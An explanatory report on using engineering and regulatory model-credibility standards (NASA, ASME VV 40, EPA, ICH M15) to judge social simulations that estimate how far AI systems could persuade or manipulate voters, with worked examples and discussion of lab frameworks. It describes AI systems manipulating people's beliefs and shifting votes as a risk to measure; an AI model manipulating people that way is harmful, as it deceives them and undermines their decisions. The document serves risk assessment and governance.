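# Engineering and Regulatory Standards for Model Credibility, Applied to Social Simulations of AI Influence

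## Background: model credibility standards and social simulations

A model credibility standard sets out how to decide whether to trust a computer model when a decision depends on it. Three well-known ones come from the United States: NASA-STD-7009, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standard VV 40 for models of medical devices, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 2009 guidance on environmental models. All three are based on the principle that people should gather more evidence about a model when more depends on its being right.

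A social simulation is a computer model in which many simulated people act and interact. Researchers use it to estimate what a real population would do. It could help set or check an AI influence threshold, the level of an AI system's power to persuade or manipulate people at which a developer or regulator must act. Testing a manipulative AI system on a whole country would be irresponsible, so simulated evidence is appealing. Model credibility standards can help determine how far to rely on that evidence.

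### One model, two decisions

Trust in a model belongs to a use of the model, and the Space Shuttle programme supplies a grim example. Ceramic tiles protected the Shuttle's underside from the heat of re-entry, and ice sometimes fell off the external fuel tank during launch. To judge whether such ice threatened the tiles, engineers used a model with the name Crater. It was a single equation, which engineers had adapted from an Apollo-era formula for micrometeoroid impacts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, gives it as

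$$p = \frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\, d\, \rho_P^{0.27}\,(V - V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

Here *p* is the depth of the hole in the tile. The projectile has length *L*, diameter *d* and density *ρ<sub>P</sub>*. *V* is the part of its velocity at right angles to the surface, and *V\** is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. *S<sub>T</sub>* and *ρ<sub>T</sub>* are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 came from experiment.

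Engineers had checked the equation against impact tests on single tiles, with projectiles of at most 3 cubic inches. Within those limits it was conservative, predicting deeper holes than the tests produced. This made it adequate for small pieces of ice on launch day.

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the Space Shuttle *Columbia* 81.9 seconds after liftoff. Engineers estimated the damage with Crater, an equation for calculating how deeply a projectile penetrates the shuttle's protective tiles. Analysts put the foam's volume at about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times that of the largest test projectile. Its diameter was about 6 inches, but Crater had been validated only up to 2. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile's thickness. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated damage in tests and did not account for the tile's tougher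 bottom layer. But they had seen it overestimate damage only with small projectiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that Crater's precision was unknown outside its validated limits.

The team also used a related equation, for the carbon panels on the wing's leading edge, outside the range for which it had been calibrated. Engineers had calibrated that equation in 1984 with small ice projectiles. It predicted that a strike at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel, and one scenario had the foam hitting at 21 degrees. The analysts judged that the panel would survive because foam is less dense than ice. In fact, the foam had breached a leading-edge panel. *Columbia* broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, and its crew of seven died.

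The equations were the same in orbit as on launch day. The decision had changed, and with it the evidence that the engineers needed.

### Credibility, verification, validation and comparator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines credibility as trust in a model's predictive capability, based on all the available evidence. Pras Pathmanathan, an FDA scientist, gave that definition in the FDA's 2024 webinar on assessing the credibility of computational modeling. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines it more loosely as the quality that elicits belief or trust in a model's results. An attractive animation could elicit that trust even without evidence that the model predicts well. The stricter sense is more useful for making decisions, because it treats credibility as justified trust in a model's results for one particular use.

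Two kinds of checking build it up. Verification is checking that the program does what its design says. For Crater, that would include confirming that the code raises *L/d* to the power 0.45 and not 0.54. It needs no observations of the world, and a program can pass perfectly while implementing a false theory. Validation is checking the model's results against the real world for the intended use, which for Crater meant measuring real holes in real tiles. (Software engineers use the same two words in other senses, as Pathmanathan warned, so a simulation team that reports having "validated" its code may not have compared anything with reality.)

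The comparator is the real-world data that the model is compared with. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021), a guide to VV 40 for biomedical researchers, states that a model cannot be validated without comparator data. A validation study should measure the difference between the model and the comparator and estimate how uncertain that difference is.

NASA uses a broader term for the comparator, "referent", which may be the system itself, a similar system, a theory, or even a more detailed simulation. This latitude is reasonable in engineering, where a detailed model of airflow may be supported by decades of wind-tunnel data. It is risky in social simulation, because researchers can find close agreement between two simulated populations and still learn nothing about people.

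### Where the standards came from and whom they bind

NASA wrote its standard in response to an action in a 2004 report, *A Renewed Commitment to Excellence*, and also took account of the *Columbia* investigators' findings. An interim version appeared in 2006 and the first full version in July 2008. Revision A followed in 2016 and revision B in March 2024. Among other changes, revision B added requirements to track a model's defects and to assess risk. It also split the credibility assessment in two, so that users now assess the model's general capability separately from the results of a particular analysis. Crater might have done respectably on capability, but the foam analysis probably would have done poorly on results.

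Revision B contains 43 requirements, each marked by the word "shall". They bind a project only where a NASA directive, contract or agreement invokes them, and a designated technical authority can approve changes to suit the project. The project must give a reason for any requirement it does not meet. Many of the requirements are duties to keep a record, and NASA explains that a duty to record an activity does not imply a duty to carry it out. A project can therefore satisfy some of them by recording that it did not do the work. This is weaker than the word "requirement" suggests, but a record of "no validation" at least gives decision-makers a warning.

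VV 40 grew out of a committee that ASME set up in 2010. Morrison, Pendy and colleagues (2018) describe close collaboration between device developers, regulatory agencies and others in the industry. ASME published the standard as *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018). That edition is still current, although ASME (2026) now calls it VVUQ 40 and has added a worked example about part of an artificial knee. The FDA has formally recognised the standard and based its own recommendations on it in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). Neither document requires manufacturers to follow the method. VV 40 has no pass mark, and ASME states that it offers no step-by-step guide or quantitative way to establish credibility and that practitioners must use engineering judgement.

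The EPA's *Guidance on the Development, Evaluation, and Application of Environmental Models* (2009) drew on published research, the agency's own white papers, Science Advisory Board reports, and a 2007 National Research Council report, *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making*. The guidance consists of recommendations. The EPA still offers it on a web page that was last updated on 25 March 2026 and carries no notice of withdrawal.

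So none of the three obliges the builder of a social simulation to do anything. A developer or regulator could still borrow the method, which is clearest in VV 40. Its users state the decision and the model's part in it (the "context of use"), grade the risk of relying on the model, and decide what evidence each aspect of the model needs. Then they collect that evidence and judge whether it is enough.

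### One simulated person, two kinds of simulation

An agent-based model is a simulation that modellers build from individual agents, each of which follows stated rules. The joint behaviour of the agents gives the result. Suppose that one agent is Ana, and that the modeller wants to know how AI-written messages might shift opinion on a ballot proposal. Ana's opinion is a number, 0.40, on a scale from 0 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favour). At this step she receives a message that argues for position 0.60. The program applies a rule of a common type, "bounded confidence", under which people listen only to views that are not too far from their own:

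$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \mu\,(m - x) \quad \text{if } |m - x| < \varepsilon, \qquad \text{otherwise } x_{\text{new}} = x$$

Ana's opinion is *x* and the message's position is *m*. The modeller has set Ana's tolerance *ε* at 0.25 and her responsiveness *μ* at 0.3. The gap between *x* and *m* is 0.20, which is within her tolerance, so her opinion moves three tenths of the way toward the message, to 0.46. A random draw then determines whether she forwards the message to her friends. The program does the same for every other agent to complete one step. After several hundred steps, the modeller counts how many agents have opinions above 0.5.

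In a population simulated with a language model, Ana is represented by a text profile, which might describe a 52-year-old nurse in Ohio who distrusts new taxes and has two children at a state school. The program prompts the model with this profile, the posts she has recently "seen" and the full AI-written message, and the model generates what Ana does next. The output might be a short reply in which she complains about the cost but concedes a point about school buildings. The program stores the reply in her history and copies it into her friends' feeds. To get an opinion it can count, the program prompts the model to answer a survey question as Ana would. Running the same step again may produce a different reply, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

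The second method appeals to people who study persuasion because the text-based Ana can react to an anecdote, a threat or a false statistic, all of which the agent-based model reduced to the number 0.60. However, nobody wrote the rule for her reactions, which come from patterns the language model learned in training. Anyone who reads the agent-based code can see why Ana moved by 0.06 and can argue that 0.3 is too high, whereas the text-based version has no single parameter to dispute. If the same language model also writes the persuasive messages, the simulated audience shares the persuader's training history in a way that no human audience does.

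### From machines to societies

NASA's standard is intended mainly for the design, manufacture and operation of NASA systems, and ASME's VV 40 is intended for medical devices. NASA encourages people to use its standard for other kinds of model, and the VV 40 subcommittee considers its framework general enough for other disciplines. These statements express confidence in the method but do not show that it works for simulating a population of voters.

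The difficulty goes deeper than subject matter. Viceconti and colleagues spell out what the usual practice of verification and validation takes for granted. They split a model's predictive error, the observed value *O* minus the predicted value *Ô*, into three parts:

$$O - \hat{O} = \alpha_I + \varepsilon_f + \nu_{f,I}$$

The first term is error in the model's input data, the second is error from what the model gets wrong about how the world works, and the third is error from solving the equations approximately. Modelers usually assume that the first averages out to zero over many measurements and that the third is negligible beside the second. They attribute the scatter in the predictive error to the input data alone. They also assume that the second stays small and fairly constant over a wide range of inputs and then grows smoothly. For example, a model of a metal part is accurate until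 the metal starts to yield, and then it gradually becomes less accurate.

Social simulations can break these assumptions. Survey data are often systematically biased because people who answer surveys differ from those who do not, and this bias does not average out. The smoothness assumption may also fail, as Ana's rule shows. Suppose the rule describes her correctly except that her true tolerance is 0.27, not 0.25. The model is exactly right for messages at positions from 0.40 up to just below 0.65. For a message at 0.66, it predicts no movement, but the real Ana moves by almost 0.08. A validation study that stopped at 0.64 would find no errors and miss the one at 0.66. That error may also spread to Ana's friends at the next step.

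The same paper says that the usual assumptions are potentially valid for agent-based models and that VV 40 "can be readily applied" to them, yet its conclusion lists them among the types that call for caution. The agents it discusses are cells and bacteria. It is more pessimistic about machine-learning models, which it says are "never truly validated" because they generally do not rest on prior knowledge of a mechanism, so people can assess them only by induction from cases. The FDA restricts its guidance to physics-based, mechanistic and other first-principles models. As Pathmanathan explained, the guidance covers the first-principles parts of a hybrid model but not standalone statistical or machine-learning models. The language model that speaks for Ana would therefore fall outside its scope. Her agent-based twin would also fit awkwardly, because bounded confidence is a modeller's hypothesis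 and is far less established than Newton's laws.

Even so, there is a reasonable case for applying these standards to social simulations. The principle that evidence should grow with the stakes depends on the decision, not on whether the model describes a hip implant or an electorate. The lack of a laboratory need not rule out validation either. According to the FDA, VV 40 tacitly assumes that validation will use well-controlled bench tests, and the agency wrote its own guidance partly to include other kinds of evidence. For example, the guidance accepts a comparison between a whole set of simulated patients and data on a real patient population, without checking each patient individually. That is close to what a social simulation would need. The EPA has also long had to judge models of rivers and air basins, which cannot be tested on a bench. But much of the structure of those models comes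 from chemistry and physics. A model of persuasion has no such basis, so anyone who applies the method to societies will have to justify each step.

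## Stating the decision and the model's part in it

Under VV 40, before anyone tests the model, users first write down the question of interest, which is the decision or concern they want the model to help settle. Experiments can often answer the same question, as Viceconti and colleagues note, so it should make sense to someone who has never heard of the model. For example, users would ask "Will this hip implant last ten years in a heavy patient?" rather than "How does the implant perform in our simulation?"

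Users then write the context of use, which states what the model will do in answering the question and what other evidence they will use. For a medical device, that evidence might include bench tests, animal studies, trials in patients or registries of past operations. VV 40 uses the term "model influence" for how much the decision depends on the model. This influence is small when a simulation agrees with three clinical trials, but total when the simulation is the only evidence. Users can grade model influence only after they list the other evidence in the context of use.

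NASA spreads the same work over the life of a model. At the start, a project records the model's intended use: which aspects of the real system it will cover, what it will do, the conditions in which the developers expect to validate it, the results they expect and the decisions those results will inform. When development ends, the project records the permissible uses, which are the purposes for which it formally allows the model. These may be narrower than the intended use because they also depend on the developers' assumptions and on the conditions in which verification and validation succeeded. When someone later proposes to use the model for a specific purpose, the project must compare that proposed use with the permissible uses and record whether the model is appropriate.

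Analysts may still run a model outside its permissible uses, but they must attach a warning to the results that gives the type of limit they exceeded, how far they exceeded it and the likely effect on the results. For the foam that hit *Columbia*, a warning on Crater's output would have read roughly that the projectile's volume was 400 times that of the largest one tested and that the effect on accuracy was unknown.

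The user guidance for a model must also include obsolescence criteria, by which NASA means changes in the real system that invalidate the model. Engineers know when someone redesigns a heat shield, but a population can change within weeks and without notice, for instance after a scandal that makes people suspicious of AI-written messages. The permissible uses of a social simulation therefore need an expiry date, or at least a list of events that would end them.

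The EPA uses "application niche" to mean the set of conditions under which using a model is scientifically defensible. Its modelling glossary treats identifying the niche as a key step in model development and advises peer reviewers to evaluate the niche. The niche is closer to NASA's permissible uses than to VV 40's context of use, because modellers can describe it without having a decision in mind. It is a poor place to start for the same reason. A modeller might correctly write that a simulation is defensible for adults in one country over a two-month campaign, and still not know whether someone will use it to plan a seminar or to release a product.

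### What a vague statement leaves out

Suppose a developer plans to "use the simulation to assess the AI system's persuasion risk." The plan names no decision, so a reviewer cannot tell whether a wrong answer would waste a week of experiments or expose millions of people to a manipulative system. VV 40 treats that difference as decision consequence, which affects how much evidence the model needs.

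The plan also doesn't name an output. For example, suppose the AI system's messages raise every voter's opinion by 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 1 in two towns of 1,000 voters each, and everyone above 0.5 votes yes. Support rises by 8 percentage points in a town where 80 voters start less than 0.02 below 0.5, but by only half a point in a town where 5 voters do. The average change in opinion is the same in both towns, but the election results may differ. The developer has to choose the quantity of interest, the model output on which the decision depends, before anyone can judge whether the simulation predicts it well.

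The plan also gives no baseline. The effect could differ depending on whether the developer compares the AI system with no messages, a human campaign or an older AI system already on the market. The developer would also have to state which people the system will reach, for how long, and with what safeguards switched on.

A precise statement of the context of use can still be wrong. Viceconti and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how bone will change around a hip implant. Engineers might validate it with measurements on synthetic bone in a laboratory. To apply it to patients, the user must supply a range of bone densities and the number of steps a patient takes in a year. If the user misjudges those figures, the conclusions may be wrong even though the model passed its tests. VV 40's check on whether the validation evidence fits the context of use will not catch this error,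 because it is in the context of use itself.

The social equivalent of the step count is the number of conversations. A developer might validate a simulation on single ten-minute chats and then write that people will use the system this way, when many will talk to it every day for months. Someone who knows how people use the product needs to read the statement, and that person may not be a modeller.

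### The decisions that companies and the EU have to make

Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation comes closer than other published thresholds to a usable question of interest. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced this "critical capability level" in September 2025, and its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the version of 17 April 2026. A critical capability level is a level of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes protective measures. A model reaches the manipulation level if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially" change what they believe and do in specified high-stakes situations, and if it is reasonable to expect additional harm on a severe scale. The baseline for additional harm is a world without generative AI. The company labels the level exploratory and warns that it may change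 substantially.

Google DeepMind (2026) described studies that measured manipulation in people. Researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned each person to a comparison without AI or to one of two AI conditions, with explicit or non-explicit steering. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and tested behaviour. They studied both efficacy, or how well manipulation works, and propensity, or how readily the model attempts it.

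Such studies measure effects on individuals, whereas the critical capability level concerns severe harm at scale. Google DeepMind gives no number for a "substantial" change or for "severe" harm. It sets alert thresholds, which are meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. These can draw on evaluation results, expert assessments and "other sources of information". The last category could include a social simulation, but the company's account of the assessment does not mention one.

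After a finding that a model has not reached the level, the company deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment. If the model has reached the level, an external release normally needs approval from the company's governance body and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. An incorrect finding of "not reached" would therefore also remove these later checks.

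To turn this level into a question of interest, someone has to specify the details, for example: "If we release this AI system in Ana's state without further safeguards, will it change support for the ballot proposal by more than 2 percentage points within eight weeks?" The 2-point figure is invented. A simulation might estimate how far support would move, but it cannot determine how much movement a society should tolerate. People have to set that limit before they can use a simulation to check whether the change would exceed it.

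The 2023 beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It graded persuasion risk from "low", for a risk that was not yet a significant problem, to "critical". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the tracked categories to three and dropped persuasion. It also left persuasion out of its "research categories", which are for possible severe risks that do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

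The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that he had thought the inclusion of persuasion very good, and he objected to its complete removal. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators. Whatever OpenAI's motive, the change removed what a simulation could help to check. A rule against political campaigning restricts what customers may do with a model, and a company can enforce it without measuring how persuasive the model is.

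A year later, OpenAI addressed manipulation again in a different document. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The new framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, with influence operations and election interference as examples. It describes three tiers of model capability for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that measures such as monitoring after release may suit these risks better than evaluations before release. Its discussion of manipulation contains no numbers and doesn't mention simulation.

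The same framework does put numbers on severe harm in general, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses from a single incident. Those figures fit a bomb or a cyberattack, but an AI system could tilt a referendum through millions of short conversations without causing such an incident. OpenAI also reports that it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This precaution is sensible, but it cannot work for manipulation until the company defines a threshold.

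A good argument for monitoring is that it records what happens with real users. But monitoring starts only once the influence has begun, and it is probably better at finding coordinated campaigns than at detecting slow changes in ordinary users' beliefs.

OpenAI was still changing its rules in the second half of 2026. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model neared a critical threshold for cyber capability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that Astra had reached that threshold, but still linked to the April 2025 update. The section headings of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, cover containment, alignment testing, monitoring and protection against misuse, but not persuasion. The rewrite could restore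 persuasion as a tracked category, but the reported reason for the rewrite was cyber risk.

Evidence about Anthropic is indirect. thezvi, criticising OpenAI's 2025 change, remarked that similar frameworks at other labs also left out persuasion, which implies that Anthropic's did. That remark is too old to establish Anthropic's position in December 2026, and it includes no measure or number that a simulation could help check.

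The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety and security commitments for developers that sign it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these developers must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They estimate how likely and how severe it is, then decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, they reduce the risk and assess it again. The developer therefore has to state what counts as acceptable, and OpenAI's public summary of its framework under the code has no number for manipulation.

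Signatories must also write risk scenarios that anticipate how each risk could arise in the real world, as the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025) explains in its analysis of the code. Social simulation is an obvious way to study these scenarios. For example, a scenario in which a campaign group uses an AI system to contact every undecided voter already contains most of the input a simulation needs.

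### Three uses of one simulation

In this example, a developer wants to release a conversational AI system in Ana's state eight weeks before the vote on the ballot proposal. The developer uses a language model to simulate a population of 10,000 adults, who talk to the AI system and to one another. The quantity of interest is the difference in support for the proposal, in percentage points, between a simulated state with the AI system and the same state without it. The program and the simulated people are the same in all three uses below.

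> **Use A: choosing experiments.** *Question of interest:* Which six of forty possible persuasion experiments should we run on volunteers? *Context of use:* We will simulate all forty, rank them by predicted effect, and run the top four, plus two drawn at random from the rest. Published experiments and our researchers' judgement will also inform the choice. Only results from volunteers will count as evidence of the AI system's power to persuade.

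A bad ranking would mostly waste money and volunteers' time. It could also leave a dangerous tactic untested if the simulation wrongly ranks it near the bottom. The two random experiments give the team some chance of noticing such an error.

> **Use B: from individuals to a population.** *Question of interest:* If we release the AI system statewide without further safeguards, will it change support for the proposal by more than 2 percentage points within eight weeks? *Context of use:* We will measure the system's effect on individuals in randomised trials. The simulation will use that effect to estimate the change in support across the state. We will consider the estimate together with the trial results and monitoring data from a limited release.

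Suppose trials show that talking to the system raises support by 3 percentage points among its users, and monitoring suggests that 20% of voters will talk to it. If the trial result holds for those voters, the direct effect on the state is 0.20 × 3 = 0.6 points. The simulation then estimates how much of the effect fades before polling day and how much users pass on to friends who never talked to the system. If it gives a total of 1.1 points, decision-makers can see that the simulation has added 0.5 points to an effect that researchers measured in people, and that the total would have to be more than three times the direct effect to exceed 2 points. Google DeepMind's randomised studies are the kind of trial that could measure the effect on users.

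> **Use C: the simulation alone.** *Question of interest:* This is either the same question as in use B or how persuasive an AI system may be before protective measures are required. *Context of use:* We will use only the simulation's estimate, without trials or monitoring data, to declare that the AI system has not crossed the threshold or to set the threshold.

Suppose the simulated people respond only half as strongly as real ones. The program outputs a change of 1.1 points and the developer declares the system below the threshold, but the true change is about 2.2. The trials in use B could have exposed this error, because simulated volunteers would have moved by about 1.5 points where real ones moved by 3, but the developer in use C has nothing that could reveal it.

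Setting a threshold this way could spread the error further. A regulator might make the simulated AI system more persuasive until support moved by 2 points, then adopt that level of persuasiveness as the limit for all developers. If the simulated people were half as responsive as real ones, the limit would be roughly twice as high as the regulator intended. It would be too lenient for every AI system later checked against it, even if those checks used excellent trials.

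There is still an argument for use C. No ethics committee would approve a trial of whether an AI system can provoke a riot, so a simulation may be the only quantitative evidence about that harm, and a regulator who ignores it may have to guess. But the lack of other evidence does not make the simulation more accurate. The regulator could treat its result as a reason for caution without using it to certify that a system is safe.

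Teams can also slide from one use into another. Suppose a team ranks experiments under use A, and six months later a release memo cites the low ranking of one tactic as evidence that it is harmless. Under NASA's rules, citing the ranking this way is a new proposed use, and the project would have to compare it with the permissible uses before anyone relied on it. Or suppose the trials in use B turn out to have measured changes in belief about trivia questions, which reveal little about votes. The decision then depends entirely on the simulation, so the developer should rewrite the context of use to describe use C instead of use B.

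## Grading the risk of relying on the model

Once a team has written down the question of interest and the context of use, it can grade model risk. VV 40 defines model risk as the possibility that a model leads people to a wrong conclusion and so to an adverse outcome. Viceconti and colleagues include a poor result for a patient, a repeat procedure, and a company's loss of revenue or reputation among the adverse outcomes. Model risk combines model influence with decision consequence, which is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. ASME plots the two on a grid, and model risk rises as either increases.

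Model risk depends on how much a decision relies on the model and how serious that decision is, not on how good the model is. Even an excellent simulation carries high model risk if a serious decision depends on it alone. If nobody acts on the results, there is almost no model risk, however bad the simulation.

### NASA's criticality matrix

NASA calls the combination "criticality" and provides this matrix in an appendix to its standard:

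| Influence of the model's results | I: Negligible consequence | II: Minor | III: Moderate | IV: Significant | V: Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5: Controlling** | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| **4: Significant** | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| **3: Moderate** | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| **2: Minor** | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| **1: Negligible** | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

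Uses of a model that fall in a red box are "clear candidates" for meeting every requirement in the standard. For uses in a yellow box, the project's managers and the technical authority decide together how far to follow the requirements. For uses in a green box, NASA sees no critical reason to follow them, though a project may still use the standard as a guide to good practice. The appendix is guidance, and projects may change the number of levels and their definitions. No grade, including red, sets a minimum accuracy for the model.

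The matrix is asymmetrical. The left column is green all the way up, so a project can base a decision entirely on a model if a wrong decision would do no harm. But the bottom row ends in yellow, so when a wrong decision could be catastrophic, managers have to consider the requirements even if the model adds almost nothing to ample evidence. That seems a sensible precaution, because people can misjudge how much a model has influenced them.

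### How other evidence lowers model influence

NASA grades a model's influence on a decision by what other evidence the decision-makers have. They might have data on the real system in its real environment, data on a similar system in a similar environment, or results from another model. For a conversational AI system in Ana's state, the real system is that AI talking to people who live there. A similar system might be an earlier version in a neighbouring state.

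| Influence | Evidence available besides the model |
|---|---|
| **5: Controlling** | None |
| **4: Significant** | No data on the real system, but either ample data on a similar one or credible results from another model |
| **3: Moderate** | Limited data on the real system and ample data on a similar one; or no data on the real system, but ample data on a similar one and credible results from another model |
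| **2: Minor** | Some data on the real system; or limited data on it, some data on a similar one and credible results from another model |
| **1: Negligible** | Ample data on the real system; or some data on it, data on a similar one and credible results from another model |

NASA gives no numbers for "limited", "some" and "ample". Engineers who test rocket engines may share a sense of how many firings are ample, but people who study AI persuasion have no such shared standard. A randomised trial with 2,000 volunteers might count as ample data on a single conversation but as no data on two months of daily use.

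Counting "another model" as evidence causes more trouble. Suppose a developer's only evidence is a population simulated with a language model, which puts the simulation's influence at level 5. The developer then repeats the simulation with a different language model, gets a similar answer, and lowers the influence to level 4. If the consequence is moderate, the grade drops from red to yellow, although nobody has observed any real people. NASA requires the other model's results to be credible, but to show that, the developer would need the data on people that it lacks. Two language models trained on much the same text may also make the same mistakes, so agreement between them should not lower the grade by itself.

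One way to catch an understated grade is to ask whether the decision would have changed if the simulation had given the opposite answer and all the other evidence had stayed the same. If so, the simulation had a large influence on the decision, however many other documents are in the file.

### What NASA counts as a consequence

NASA's table of consequences has nine rows: personnel, hardware, equipment, facilities, operational status, capabilities, schedules, cost and mission success criteria. Four of them show the range:

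| | I: Negligible | II: Minor | III: Moderate | IV: Significant | V: Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Personnel** | No real harm | Harm that needs only first aid | Slight injury or work-related illness | Serious injury or work-related illness | Death or lasting disability |
| **Schedules** | No effect | Minor effect, but none on major milestones | Internal delays, but no effect on major milestones | Effect on major milestones | Missed mission windows |
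| **Cost (example)** | None | Under 5% of programme budget | Over 5% | Over 10% | Over 15% |
| **Mission success criteria** | None missed | None missed | A few missed | Many missed | Most or all missed |

NASA gives the cost percentages as examples, and each project should agree on its own numerical breakpoints with its managers and the technical authority. NASA interprets "personnel" broadly enough to include the public, but the row is still about injury and illness.

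Suppose the AI system raises support for the ballot proposal by 2 percentage points among 4 million voters. That adds 80,000 yes votes, perhaps enough to change the law. But the consequence is negligible under the table's criteria, taken literally, because nobody needs first aid, no equipment breaks, and the developer stays on schedule and within budget. The negligible column is green even when the model has controlling influence, so the developer could release the system based on the simulation alone.

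NASA did not intend the table for referendums and invites users to adapt it, so anyone who borrows the matrix for that purpose needs to adapt the table too. Someone would have to decide how much AI influence makes a vote unfair before a regulator could fit elections into the last row by treating a fair vote as a "mission success criterion", and that is the question the row was supposed to settle.

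### What environmental and drug regulators add

The EPA uses a graded approach instead of a matrix. Its *Training Module on the Evaluation of Best Modeling Practices* explains that this approach fits the evaluation to the decision because no single design suits every model. The cost of the decision, the controversy around it and the novelty of the method affect how much scrutiny a model needs. According to the EPA's *Model Evaluation* page, an expert panel similarly advised the agency that evaluation plans should reflect a model's scientific complexity, its potential to set a precedent, how far earlier evaluations still apply, and the projected impact of the decision.

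NASA's matrix does not include precedent, which matters a great deal for social simulation. The first regulator to accept a simulated population as evidence that an AI system is safe will make the same argument easier for every later developer. Earlier evaluations also need scrutiny, because a team that replaces the language model behind its simulated people cannot assume that last year's tests still apply. Under the EPA's approach, however, two reviewers can weigh the same factors and reach different conclusions, with no common scale on which to compare them.

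Drug regulators have kept ASME's two-part test and added to it. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines, adopted its M15 guideline on 29 January 2026. The European Medicines Agency published the text as *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), which took effect in the EU on 23 July. The FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* page dates the agency's final version, *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), to 3 June. That version credits VV 40 for some of its concepts and is not binding.

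M15 has a wider scope than the FDA's guidance on medical devices, which leaves out standalone machine-learning models. M15's list of methods includes agent-based models, artificial intelligence and machine learning. M15 would therefore cover both of Ana's simulated versions, but only if the question were about a drug.

Under M15, companies rate model influence and the "consequence of wrong decision" as low, medium or high, and must justify each rating. Model risk is low if both ratings are low and high if both are high. When they differ, the more influential of the two may determine the result. The consequence rating covers both the severity of the harm and the likelihood that a wrong decision would cause it. M15 has a separate rating, "model impact", for how far the proposed use of modelling departs from what regulators normally expect. This resembles the EPA's concern with novelty. A simulated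 electorate would probably rate high on model impact, since regulators have no settled practice for such evidence.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft on AI models in drug decisions, applies the same test to two invented cases. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone determines which trial participants may go home after a dose and which must stay under observation for 24 hours. Influence and consequence are both high, so model risk is high. In the other, an AI model uses images to check the volume in every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume directly in a representative sample from each batch, so the model's influence is low and model risk is medium.

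Under the draft, users should also judge decision consequence from the question of interest alone, ignoring how they plan to use the model. A developer therefore cannot rate the harm from a manipulative AI system as moderate on the grounds that the simulation will be only one input among several. The rating for model influence already accounts for the other inputs, so counting them here too would lower the risk grade twice for the same reason.

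The draft is nearly two years old and still not final. In mid-2026, Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* listed it as "still pending finalization", and the FDA's list of new drug guidance showed no final version by 20 October. The delay may continue. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the agency had lost its commissioner and its chief AI officer, although the acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority. The final version may have a new title, because the FDA (2026) now calls AI "super intelligence" under an executive order.

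### A row for changes in belief

A row for social harm has to separate harmful changes from other changes. If an AI system corrects a false rumour about a polling station, thousands of people change their minds and are better off. The row should therefore be limited to changes that people would reject if they understood how the system had produced them, and changes towards false beliefs or damaging choices. Deciding which changes belong there is partly a political judgement that can't be settled by simulation.

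An average is also not enough to describe the size of the change. The average change is 0.01 whether each of 4 million voters moves by 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1, or 1% of them move from firmly against to firmly in favour and nobody else moves. A society might reasonably worry more about the second case, in which the system reversed the views of 40,000 people. The row needs to record how many people change, by how much, for how long, and whether the change is concentrated in one group.

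M15's demand for likelihood as well as severity is harder to meet than it looks. A rise of 2 points in support changes the result of a vote only if support would otherwise have been between 48% and 50%. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a close race. For one ballot, the developer might call a changed result unlikely. If the company releases the same system before fifty independent ballots of this kind, the chance of changing at least one result is

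$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 0.995$$

and the expected number of changed results is five. The likelihood has to cover the whole release, and a developer that grades each ballot separately will understate it.

How easily people can detect a harm also matters, and the FDA's draft notes that some risk-management tools take this into account. Sampling can reveal a faulty batch of vials, but a slow change in what people believe may be indistinguishable from ordinary politics, and then nobody will know to reverse it.

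With invented wording, the row might look like this:

| I: Negligible | II: Minor | III: Moderate | IV: Significant | V: Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting change that researchers can detect | Changes that fade within days and affect no important choice | Lasting false beliefs or damaging choices in a small group | Changes that could reverse a close vote, or that damage the health or finances of many people | Changes that lead to deaths, or to a collective decision that people cannot undo |

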